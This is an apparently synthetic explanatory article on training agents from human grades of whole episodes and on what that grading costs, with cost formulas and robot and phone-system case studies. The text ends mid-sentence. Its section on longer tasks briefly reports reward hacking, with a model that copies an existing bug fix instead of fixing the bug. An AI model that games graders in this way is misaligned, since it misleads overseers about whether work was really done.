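# Human grades for whole episodes as a reward signal, and what the grading costs

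## What it means to grade a whole episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot, or a program that acts on a computer) attempts a task many times. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more frequent. Where possible, a program computes the reward, for example from the score in a video game. For many useful tasks, nobody knows how to write that program, but a person can supply the reward by judging each attempt when it is over. In the simplest arrangement, this judgement is the only information the training algorithm gets about how well the attempt went.

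*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. It is unclear how much reward a single movement of the gripper deserves, but a person can check fairly easily whether the clothes ended up properly folded. An episode is one complete attempt, from the crumpled pile to the moment the robot finishes or runs out of time. The trajectory is the record of everything the robot observed and did during the episode. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses its next action. The grade is the person's judgement of the episode, given once at its end. In online reinforcement learning, the current policy keeps producing new episodes, and the training algorithm keeps updating the policy from them.

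An episode of $H$ steps has the trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, where $s_t$ is the robot's situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes there. The grade $y_\tau$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Chatterji and colleagues treat the grade as partly random. Each trajectory has some probability of passing, which the learner does not know, so two identical attempts can receive different grades. The learner aims to find a policy that passes as often as possible.

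### The training loop

Training on grades repeats the same few steps:

1. The current policy controls the robot from a starting state, such as a shirt lying crumpled in a basket.
2. The episode ends when the robot has finished or the time is up.
3. A person grades the episode.
4. The training algorithm changes the policy so that behaviour from well-graded episodes becomes more likely.
5. The changed policy makes new attempts, and these need grades of their own.

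The update is the difficult part, because a single grade has to serve for a great many actions. A robot arm that receives fifty commands a second gets 10,000 of them in an episode of 200 seconds. The plainest method is the policy gradient, which Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, write down for the case where the learner sees only one total per episode. With $G(\tau)$ for the grade, it is

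$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G(\tau)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

Here $V$ is the average grade the policy earns, $\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_h$ in situation $s_h$, and $\nabla$ marks the direction in which to change the network's parameters. The update makes every action in an episode more probable, in proportion to the episode's grade. A passing grade therefore makes even the clumsy actions more probable. Useful actions become more probable than clumsy ones only over many episodes, because they occur more often in passes than in failures. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a grade is called credit assignment, and it is a large part of why this kind of training needs so many episodes.

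*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate update, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied to real laundry. Each episode is labeled a success or a failure, and a fixed rule converts the label into rewards: −1 for each step before the last, 0 for a successful last step, and a large negative constant for a failed one. A second network, the value function, learns from these rewards to predict how many steps remain until success. An action is tagged "positive" if the prediction after it, allowing for the time spent, compares well enough with the prediction before it, and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the recorded actions with their tags, and the deployed robot then runs with the tag set to "positive". This method turns one label per episode into a tag for each action, but the tags are only as good as the value function's predictions.

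Amin and colleagues run the loop in batches. They collect a set of episodes, retrain both networks on everything gathered so far, and then collect more. They trained one policy on eleven types of garment and tested it on one of the hardest, the button-up shirt, where the full method more than doubled the number of successful folds per hour. People also gave demonstrations to start the training, and in some episodes an expert took over the controls to correct a mistake, so the gain does not measure what grades alone can do.

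### Reasons to grade the whole

People could in principle reward each action separately, but Efroni and colleagues explain why they seldom will. To train a self-driving car this way, someone would have to score every action in every situation. That person might refuse because of the "Sisyphean nature of this task", or take longer than the developers can wait. In the paper's other example, users who have to rate each screen of an interface lose patience and may start to think worse of the interface, which would change their ratings.

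With a grade at the end, developers also don't have to write a separate reward function for each task. Amin and colleagues use the same reward rule for folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso, and change only the definition of success. For T-shirts and shorts, success means folding one item and stacking it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. In a stricter variant with a single orange T-shirt, the collar must also face up. A person can apply these standards after reading them once, but writing a program to recognise a correctly folded collar from camera images would take much more work.

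The grade can also depend on the whole course of the episode. The usual theory of reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the present situation and action, but many human standards do not have that form. For example, *ALOE* (2026), a method for training robot policies, includes a laundry task in which the robot fails if it starts to fold before it has flattened the garment, shakes the garment repeatedly, or flattens it again in the middle of folding. Whether flattening is right therefore depends on what the robot has already done.

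Theorists have handled this in two ways. Efroni and colleagues keep the Markovian assumption. They treat an episode's score as the sum of unseen rewards for the individual steps, so with enough episodes the learner can estimate those rewards by least squares, much as one could work out the price of each item from receipts that show only totals. Chatterji and colleagues do without step rewards. They describe the trajectory by a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$ and model the probability of a pass as an S-shaped function of the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\phi(\tau)$, where the weights $\mathbf{w}$ are unknown. This is closer to how people grade, and they prove that learning is still possible, but the best policy may have to remember the episode so far, which makes it harder to compute.

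Grading whole episodes is not necessarily easy. A grader can tell whether a shirt is neatly folded by looking at the result, but has to watch the attempt to know whether the robot shook it too often. Even grades based on the result can be inconsistent. In an experiment in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), an operator folded a towel into a triangle with a remote-controlled robot arm, and people who inspected the results sometimes gave different labels to end states that looked much the same. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) claim that a stretch of an episode, such as one junction or one parking manoeuvre in a car journey, is easier to judge than either a single action or the full drive. That is plausible for long episodes with natural breaks, but they offer it as motivation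 for their mathematics and did not time anyone grading. The opposite claim, that whole episodes are easier to judge than single steps, also lacks such timings.

### Grades, scores and comparisons

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2025) surveyed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and used them to classify human feedback along nine dimensions. Three of these are enough to distinguish grades from similar kinds of feedback: how much behaviour the person judges, how many answers they can choose from, and whether they judge a piece of behaviour on its own or relative to another.

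| Kind of judgement | What the person judges | What the person gives | With the laundry robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step reward | one action in one situation | a number | +1 for this movement of the gripper |
| Segment feedback | a stretch of an episode | thumbs up or down, or a number | thumbs up for the flattening |
| Pass-or-fail grade | a whole episode | pass or fail | pass: folded and stacked in time |
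| Grade on several levels | a whole episode | a level from 0 to $K-1$ | 3 on a scale up to 4: folded, one sleeve out |
| Comparison | two pieces of behaviour | which of them is better | the second attempt beats the first |

Pass or fail is the coarsest grade. Early in training it can be useless: if the robot fails every time, all the grades are 0 and give no hint which failure came closest. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, therefore let the person choose among $K$ levels. The learner estimates how probable each level is for a given trajectory and maximises the expected score,

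$$R(\tau) = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} i \cdot P(y_\tau = i).$$

This formula treats the levels as evenly spaced, so the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 3 to 4, but a grader may not mean them that way. Elahi and colleagues argue that a few levels are easier for people to assign than an exact number and carry more information than a pass or a fail. They tested the method in simulated grid worlds, which does not establish how consistently people would use the levels.

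A comparison ranks two attempts without scoring either. It can rank two failures, which a pass-or-fail grade cannot, and Chatterji and colleagues accordingly describe their binary grade as even weaker feedback than preferences between trajectories. But a comparison does not show whether the better attempt was any good, and the person has to look at two pieces of behaviour to give one answer.

### Why each new policy needs new grades

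Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about this kind of training in early posts on the website Arbital because of his interest in safety. Arbital's *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* (reinforcement learning) describes much the same setting as above, in which a learner goes through a series of episodes, interacts with an unknown environment in each, eventually receives a real-valued reward, and tries to make the total high. The learner's regret is the gap between the reward it collects and the reward a fixed policy would have collected over the same episodes. A learner counts as "human-level" if its total comes close to what a particular person's behaviour would have earned, and the regret then indicates how much training it took to get there.

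Christiano asks whether someone with a good algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning could use it to build an AI that is both safe and useful. He considers this a central case because it assumes so little. He argues that any algorithm that performs well across a range of real-world environments could also perform well in episodic reinforcement learning, so anyone able to build powerful AI at all could probably build a strong episodic learner. The case is also hard, because a capable episodic learner might be very good at acquiring resources and influence while nobody knows how to make it use them as its owners would want. Christiano also assumes that the learner tries to do well in each episode separately and does not trade one episode off against another, which he acknowledges is optimistic.

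That definition leaves open where the reward comes from. If people provide it, somebody has to pay for their time, which is the subject of Arbital's *Efficient feedback*. Christiano starts from image classification, where people label pictures once and many models then train on the same labels. This works because the pictures and their correct labels don't depend on which model is being trained.

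His contrasting example is a system that answers questions. One could train it on a database of questions with answers written by people, which, like the labelled pictures, could be reused for one model after another. But this training gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one, and it pushes the system to answer as a person would even where it could do better. The alternative is to have a person score the answers that a particular system gives. There are far too many possible answers to score in advance, and the system gives different answers as it changes, so people have to keep scoring for as long as the training continues. When agents act in an environment, different agents also bring about different situations, and they need feedback on those.

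In the laundry example, an untrained policy might drop the shirt in most episodes, and the robot learns from the grades to hold on to it. Some rounds later, the robot folds every shirt but leaves the collar facing down. The early grades contain no information about collars, because no early episode got that far.

The old grades are still accurate, since a dropped shirt is still a failure, and Amin and colleagues keep the episodes of earlier policies in their training data. But those grades become less relevant to the choices the policy now faces. Scores can also become outdated in a way that pass-or-fail grades against a fixed standard do not. An attempt that earned top marks in the first week may be mediocre by the fifth, and Christiano points out that scores would need constant readjustment as the system improves, while a model of comparisons could remain in use.

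Christiano thought that more human involvement generally made AI systems easier to control, and he saw its cost as an obstacle to both research and practice. The remedies he listed were to train a model to predict the person's ratings, to ask the person only about the most informative cases, and to learn from both rated and unrated data, which he elsewhere calls semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

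The amount of grading varies enormously with the method. The robot in *Value as Memory* (2026) learned to fold laundry from 90 demonstrations and 50 warm-up episodes, followed by online rounds of 15 episodes each, with a limit of 240 seconds for a successful fold. A person could watch one round in about an hour. A policy that starts without demonstrations may fail for a very long time before its first success, and each failure needs a grade too. The hours of grading needed to get a good enough policy depend on how many episodes it takes, what share of them a person grades, and how long the person spends on each.

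## How much human work it takes to grade every episode

These quantities combine into one formula:

$$\text{hours} = N \times f \times k \times (w + j)$$

Grading takes $Nfk(w + j)$ hours of human work. $N$ is the number of episodes in the training run, and $f$ is the share of them that people grade, so $f = 1$ when every episode gets a human grade. $k$ people grade each of those episodes, and each person spends $w$ hours watching or reading an episode and $j$ hours judging it. Multiplying the total hours by an hourly wage gives the cost.

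Halving $N$, $f$, $k$ or the wage halves the cost. The formula adds $w$ and $j$, so shortening one helps much only if it makes up a large part of their sum. Someone who takes four minutes to watch a robot fold a shirt and five seconds to decide on the grade saves almost nothing by deciding faster.

| Factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| $N$, episodes | algorithms that learn more from each episode; demonstrations to start from |
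| $f$, share graded by people | a model that predicts the grade; a rule for picking the most useful episodes to grade; AI graders or users who supply the other grades |
| $k$, graders per episode | standards clear enough that one opinion will do |
| $w$, watching or reading | faster video, shorter clips, summaries |
| $j$, judging | a simpler question |
| wage | tasks that people without special training can grade |

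Researchers used simpler versions of this formula for a related job, in which a person watches an agent during training and stops it from doing damage. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on Atari games in *Trial without Error*. They declared certain events catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and a person blocked every action that would have caused one. Two of the authors watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. A classifier trained on their decisions then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

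Pong was a favourable case because its catastrophes were easy to recognise and frequent enough to provide examples. If they had been rarer, the person would have had to watch far more ordinary play to collect as many examples. Saunders and colleagues estimated that such a case would take 110 days, and they concluded that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021), which describes a similar method, calculates the human time as the time per label multiplied by the number of labels. Each label took only about 0.1 seconds, because only hitting an obstacle counted as unsafe. The human phase still lasted about three hours in two simulated tasks and about five in a third. Since each label was already so quick, the researchers tried to reduce the number of labels, for example by sometimes starting the agent right next to the obstacle so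 that the person saw dangerous moments sooner. In both projects people judged single actions, which take much less time to review than whole episodes.

### Three worked cases

If an agent needs 1,000 hours of game play and one person watches all of it at normal speed, the watching alone takes 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. At an assumed $30 an hour, this costs $30,000. The watching time is the same for 1,000 long episodes as for 6,000 short ones, but each episode also takes time to grade. At ten seconds per grade, 6,000 episodes add about 17 hours. Showing the video at four times normal speed would reduce the watching to 250 hours, if the grader can still follow the game.

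The 1,000-hour figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, calls direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The people in that study instead compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took 3 to 5 seconds per pair.

The second case is a language model that learns from grades on its responses. Each response is one episode. Suppose training takes 500 updates, and for each update the model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. That is 500 × 64 × 16 = 512,000 responses. If one person spends a minute grading each response, the grading takes about 8,533 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work. At $30 an hour, it costs $256,000. All of these inputs are assumptions.

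In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang look at MiniMax-M1, a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its reinforcement learning used about 140,000 samples, and the training compute cost about $500,000. If the model had written 16 responses for each sample and people had spent a minute grading each response, the grading would have taken about 37,000 hours and cost $1.12 million, more than twice as much as the compute.

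Sixteen responses per sample may also be too few. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, give a figure of 64 attempts per task for DeepSeek-R1. With 64 responses per sample, the grading bill in the MiniMax example rises to about $4.5 million, or nine times the cost of the compute. The minute per response and the wage are still assumptions, and the example only shows what it would cost to have humans grade a run of that size.

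In the third case, an agent does office work or programming on a computer. It attempts 20,000 tasks, and an expert spends 30 minutes grading each attempt, which takes 10,000 hours in total. Experts cost more than the graders in the second case. At an assumed $80 an hour, the grading costs $800,000.

This case has only a twenty-fifth as many episodes as the second but costs three times as much. Half an hour per episode may also be too little time for the expert. Erdil and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI developers, wrote in August 2025 that the record of one attempt at a frontier task already averaged around 100,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. If a token is about three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading such a record takes five hours, so an expert could read only a tenth of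 it in half an hour. Reading all 20,000 records in full would take 100,000 hours and cost $8 million.

### Longer tasks take longer to grade

An expert could skip most of the record and check only the result, but the result may not show everything that matters, as with the robot that shakes the garment too often. For Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI developers and from companies that build training environments, the simulated workplaces in which agents practise. The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. A model asked to fix a bug, for instance, may look up the solution or find a later version of the code that already has the fix. A grader who looks only at the repaired code would pass this attempt. To catch the cheating, the grader has to read at least some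 of what the agent did, which raises $w$.

The judging time $j$ also grows, because a longer task usually produces more to judge. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same automatic tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. A grader may only need to run a short function to judge it, but judging a large change to a commercial system takes someone who understands the system and can tell whether the change will cause trouble later. Such people also earn more, so both the hours and the wage rise.

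Models can now do much longer tasks than before. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest its tasks can measure reliably.

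These are times for doing a task, and checking someone else's work is usually faster. If checking takes a tenth as long, a 320-minute task takes 32 minutes to grade, close to the half hour in the third case. A 16-hour task takes 96 minutes to grade, so grading 20,000 such episodes takes 32,000 hours and costs $2.56 million. The figure of a tenth is a guess. It could be much lower for a spreadsheet with one correct total and much higher for a legal analysis in which any paragraph might contain a mistake.

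Developers cannot avoid this by training only on short tasks, because a model learns little from tasks it always completes or always fails. Many developers use algorithms that compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce what the better attempts did, so the grades have to differ. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts.

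At that success rate, much of the grading produces no learning. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, a group of 16 attempts contains no pass 72% of the time. In the third case, graders would spend eight hours on such a group, and their grades would provide no training signal. On average, they would grade 50 attempts, at a cost of $2,000, for each success. Obvious failures may take much less than half an hour to grade, which would reduce the time and cost, but a near miss can take longer than a clear pass.

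### Waiting and fatigue

The formula counts the hours of work but not the time the agent waits for the grades. Because each update needs new episodes, the training algorithm may have to stop until people have graded them.

In the second case, each update needs 64 × 16 = 1,024 grades, which would take a single grader about 17 hours. A hundred graders working at the same time would take about ten minutes, and over 500 updates the pauses for grading would add up to 85 hours. The total work is still 8,533 hours. If the graders all work the same eight-hour day, the 85 hours spread over about eleven working days, and the computers may also sit idle overnight.

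Idle computers cost money too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that renting one AI training chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. If the run in the second case used 500 of these chips, each idle hour would cost $750 to $1,500. The 85 hours of waiting would then cost about $64,000 to $128,000, or a quarter to a half as much as the $256,000 for grading, on top of that amount. Developers could reduce this cost by using the chips for other work in the meantime.

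The graders also have to wait while the model writes its next responses and the algorithm updates it. If the wait is as long as the grading and the developers pay for it, the wage bill doubles. Alternating between training two models would keep both the graders and the chips busy, but a team with one model to train may have no use for a second.

Another option is to continue training while the grades come in, though the grades then refer to episodes from an older policy. The policy has probably changed little if the grades arrive ten minutes late, but if they take a week, many of them may concern mistakes that the agent no longer makes, like the dropped shirts in the laundry example.

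For a robot, the wait for a grade is usually shorter. A folding attempt takes several minutes, and a person who watches it live can grade it within seconds of the end. Simulated agents can act much faster than anyone can watch, so the person limits the speed of the process. Saunders and colleagues had to slow down their Atari games for this reason. They warn that slowing a simulation to human speed may make learning impractically slow, and that a person cannot step in at all when a real-world task moves too fast.

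Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, list fatigue and multitasking among the reasons robots cannot ask people for feedback all the time. In their method, the robot can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait a while after each one, which they argue avoids bursts of questions that would tire the operator. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a program in place of the operator, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people tire.

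The formula treats a grader's eighth hour like the first. In practice, graders need breaks, and a tired grader may take longer over each episode or make more mistakes. If graders can work carefully for only five of the eight hours they are paid for, the second case takes about 13,650 paid hours instead of 8,533, and the cost rises from $256,000 to about $410,000. The five hours are an assumption, and the right number surely depends on the material, since watching a robot fold hundreds of similar shirts is tiring in a different way from checking hundreds of different contracts.

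### Human data compared with compute

A few hundred thousand dollars is a small expense for the largest AI developers. People disagree about whether human work is a large part of these developers' costs, partly because the published estimates measure different things.

Zhu and Kang argue that human data costs more than compute. They compared the total 2024 revenues of large data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, with the total reported costs of training top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1-405B. The revenues were about 3.1 times the training costs. Zhu and Kang also estimate that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. However, they acknowledge that the increase in labelling costs mostly reflects Mercor's extraordinary growth, and they do not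 expect it to continue.

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as compute. Zhu and Kang count only the final training run of each released model. Before that run, developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs made up only 9.6%. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, over slightly different periods.

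With any of these three shares, human data costs less than total development compute, which reverses the result. If final runs made up 9.6% of development compute across the industry, a labelling bill of 3.1 times the cost of the final runs would equal about 30% of the cost of all development compute. With MiniMax's share, it would equal about 70%. The conversion is rough because it applies one company's share to many, and MiniMax's share in particular rests on an uncertain estimate for one video model.

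The estimate of spending on human data is also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, while SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, puts it above $1.4 billion, which would make human data look more expensive. The total of labelling companies' revenues also includes any work they did for other customers and leaves out labelling that AI developers did with their own staff.

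Zhu and Kang support their argument with two examples, both of which assume a price of $100 per labelled item. At that price, the 140,000 samples for MiniMax-M1 would have cost $14 million, 28 times the training compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, 600 items would have cost $60,000, against $360 for compute. They note that human data would still cost more than compute in both examples if the true price were a tenth of their guess. For MiniMax-M1, however, human data would cost less than compute at a price below about $3.60 per item, and some kinds of judgement are that cheap, such as a one-minute grade, which costs 50 cents at $30 an hour.

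Barber and Denain reach the opposite conclusion about one fast-growing part of the market, the environments and tasks used in reinforcement learning. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They call this "still a fraction of compute costs" and compare it with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported a higher figure of $32 billion for OpenAI's planned spending on model training in 2026.

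A fairer comparison is between Anthropic's spending on environments and its own spending on compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on environments, half a year's spending would be about 8% of that $5.93 billion. The $1 billion was only under discussion, though, and developers also pay people for things other than environments. Anthropic's compute spending has also kept growing, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to an estimate on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

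Some writers expect spending on human data to catch up with spending on compute. Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complementary, so it makes no sense to spend thousands of dollars of compute training on a $100 task. They predicted that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars on each task. Their company would benefit from this, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue predicts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030.

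In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would have cost to pay people to write the training texts of 64 language models from scratch. They argue that this pay should be the largest cost of building a model. Developers mostly did not pay for those texts, so the estimate reflects what Kandpal and Raffel think writers deserve and doesn't show what developers spend.

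None of these estimates separates the cost of grading episodes from the cost of writing questions, answers and tasks, so grading alone could cost far less than the totals. Developers also have a reason to avoid human grading, because a person has to grade each attempt separately, while an automatic grader can be reused on as many attempts as the training needs. According to Barber and Denain, a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and typically comes with an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests or a language model that applies a list of criteria.

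At the rates in the third case, one human grade costs $40. Five grades cost as much as a cheap task with its automatic grader, and fifty cost as much as an expensive one. Grading 64 attempts at a single task by hand would cost $2,560, and the developer would have to pay again for the next training run. Erdil and colleagues projected that compute for the same number of attempts would cost $480, even with records five times as long as those of August 2025.

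## Spoken dialogue systems and robots trained on people's grades

People can afford to grade every episode if a grade costs little compared with the episode itself. A robot that takes three minutes to fold a shirt ties up a machine, and usually also a person, who lays out the next shirt and watches for trouble. If this person also marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, that takes a few more seconds. As a ratio,

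$$\rho = \frac{k\,(w+j)\,c}{E}.$$

The numerator is the cost of grading one episode, where $c$ is the hourly wage and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for the grading hours. $E$ is every other cost of the episode, including the work of anyone who has to be there. If someone watches the episode for another reason, the cost of watching belongs in $E$ and only the judging time $j$ stays in the numerator. When $\rho$ is small, a developer who can pay for the episodes can also pay for the grades.

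Telephone services and physical robots should have a small $\rho$. People took part in training the telephone service NJFun and the robot-learning methods RECAP, HIL-SERL and GEAR, but of these, only RECAP trained its policies on people's grades of whole episodes.

### A telephone guide to New Jersey

NJFun was an experimental phone service that helped people find things to do in New Jersey. It asked callers for an activity, a town and a time of day, then read out matching entries from a database. Because the speech recogniser made mistakes, the system had to decide how open its questions should be and whether to confirm callers' answers. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) used reinforcement learning to make these decisions in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2002.

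They described each moment of a call by seven features, such as which item the system was asking for and the recogniser's confidence score, which gave 62 possible states. In 42 of them the system could choose between two actions, so there were $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. During training it chose at random. Fifty-four AT&T employees completed 311 calls with set tasks, such as finding a morning wine tasting near Lambertville.

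From these calls, Singh and colleagues counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. These counts gave estimates of the probabilities $P$ and the average rewards $R$ in the equation

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward by the end of the call if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. Under the learned policy, the system takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. It opens with "How may I help you?", asks narrower questions if it has to repeat itself, and usually confirms what it heard when the recogniser's confidence is low.

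At the end of each call, NJFun asked the caller to say "good", "so-so" or "bad". Singh and colleagues collected these answers but trained the system on a computed reward instead. They had assigned the callers' tasks, so a program could compare the system's database query with the task and give a reward of 1 if all three items matched and −1 otherwise.

Another 21 employees then tested the learned policy in 124 calls. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%, with a p-value of 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A measure that gave partial credit improved significantly. The gain came from callers who had already done two tasks, whose completion rate rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two tasks, the rate fell from 66% to 55%, though this could be due to chance.

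Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with five fixed policies that designers commonly use, using the training calls that happened to follow each one. The learned policy did better than all five, but there were only 5 to 15 calls per fixed policy, and the difference from the fixed policy most similar to it was far from statistically significant. The comparison is also biased towards the learned policy, because the same calls were used to choose it.

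The callers' own ratings did not improve. The average went from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, a change well within chance. The program and the callers therefore seem to have measured different things. Training on the ratings might have produced a different policy, but the experiment cannot show whether callers would have liked it better.

In NJFun's training, the calls took far more time than the ratings. Singh and colleagues give the calls' length in utterances, not minutes, but if each call took three minutes, the 311 calls took about 15.5 hours. At five seconds each, the ratings would have taken 26 minutes, which makes $\rho$ about 3%. It is this low because the callers had just been through the whole episode they were rating. Someone who wanted to grade the recordings later by a new standard would have to listen to all 15.5 hours.

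A public service could not use NJFun's automatic reward, because the reward depends on knowing what each caller wants. The service would have to ask callers whether they got what they wanted, and some later dialogue systems ask only when their own estimate of the call's success is uncertain.

### Shirts, boxes and espresso

Physical Intelligence trained its laundry robot with a method that Amin and colleagues named RECAP. They write that it depends on people for labelling, corrections and resetting the scene. To measure success rates, the researchers had raters judge each episode on several aspects of quality, then combined these judgements into a pass or a fail. Episodes that tested one version of a policy also became training data for the next, so the same judgement could be used for both testing and training.

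Amin and colleagues' paper describes human labelling, and its policies train on failures as well as successes. A review article, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), contradicts the paper on both points, stating that a vision-language model labels the episodes and that the failures are thrown away.

The method tags an action as positive or negative by comparing the value function's prediction at that moment with its prediction 50 steps (one second) later. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered that share to about 10%, because the demonstrations had produced a policy that was reliable but slow. Actions by a person who took over the controls always counted as positive.

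The T-shirt and shorts task comes closest to a test of grades alone. The policy started from demonstrations, but the two rounds of practice, with 300 episodes each on four robots, included no corrections. Successful folds per hour rose by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, so nearly all the grades in the second round must have been passes, which carry little information. Most of the later gain was in speed, which the reward rule measures by elapsed time. The grades still mattered, because without them the robot could have become faster by folding badly.

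Amin and colleagues left out corrections here because the robot had become almost as fast as the expert and was hard to correct. People can still grade a robot's performance when they can no longer improve it by taking over.

In the variant with a single orange T-shirt, the label mattered more because the time an episode takes doesn't show whether the collar faces up. The final policy succeeded 97% of the time. The main text reports two rounds of 600 episodes without corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 with corrections. If the appendix is right, the result does not show that grades alone removed the mistake.

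The other tasks relied on corrections. For espresso, the researchers collected 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections, so an expert had to be ready to take over in more than half of the episodes. For boxes, they ran two rounds in a factory, each with 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but was twice the starting figure by the end of the second.

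Amin and colleagues do not report how long the grading took. At ten seconds per label, grading 600 T-shirt episodes would take an hour and 40 minutes. Running those episodes could take up to 33 hours of robot time, since each was allowed 200 seconds. If a person needed 30 seconds to put each garment back in the basket, the resets would take five hours, three times as long as the grading. Before these episodes, the model had also learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks.

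Some later robot projects use even fewer episodes. *Value as Memory* runs online rounds of 15 laundry attempts, and judging each round at the same speed would take two and a half minutes.

### Success detectors and remote helpers

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used HIL-SERL to teach robot arms jobs such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard. A person supervised the robot during training and could have graded each attempt by pressing a key, but the reward normally came from a trained success detector.

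An operator steered the robot through the task to make the detector, recording about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. This usually took around five minutes. The detector was generally more than 95% accurate on test examples, and the researchers sometimes added examples to fix its mistakes.

Luo and colleagues do not compare the detector with human grading. One likely reason they used it is that the attempts were short. The trained robots finished most tasks in 2.4 to 13.6 seconds, so a person would have had to grade several attempts a minute while also holding the 3D mouse used for corrections.

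Nearly every task took one to two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. The robots then succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. Policies trained by imitation, most of them with a similar amount of human correction, had an average success rate of 49.7%.

Most of the human work went into supervision. Collecting examples for the detector took five minutes, about 6% of the hour and a half of training for the memory card task. People also gave 20 to 30 demonstrations per task and reset some scenes by hand. When the researchers removed the demonstrations and corrections on three tasks, the robots never succeeded. With ten times the usual number of demonstrations but no corrections, the robot flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted a car dashboard panel.

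*ReF-HIL* (2026) keeps this division of labour. Each of its five tasks starts with 20 demonstrations, after which a person corrects the robot with the same kind of mouse.

GEAR, an earlier project, tried to do without a person in the room. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, let a robot practise without resets by making it alternate between reaching a goal and returning to the start. A website showed remote workers two situations the robot had been in and asked which was closer to the goal. From the answers, a model learned a distance $d$ to the goal $g$, using the formula

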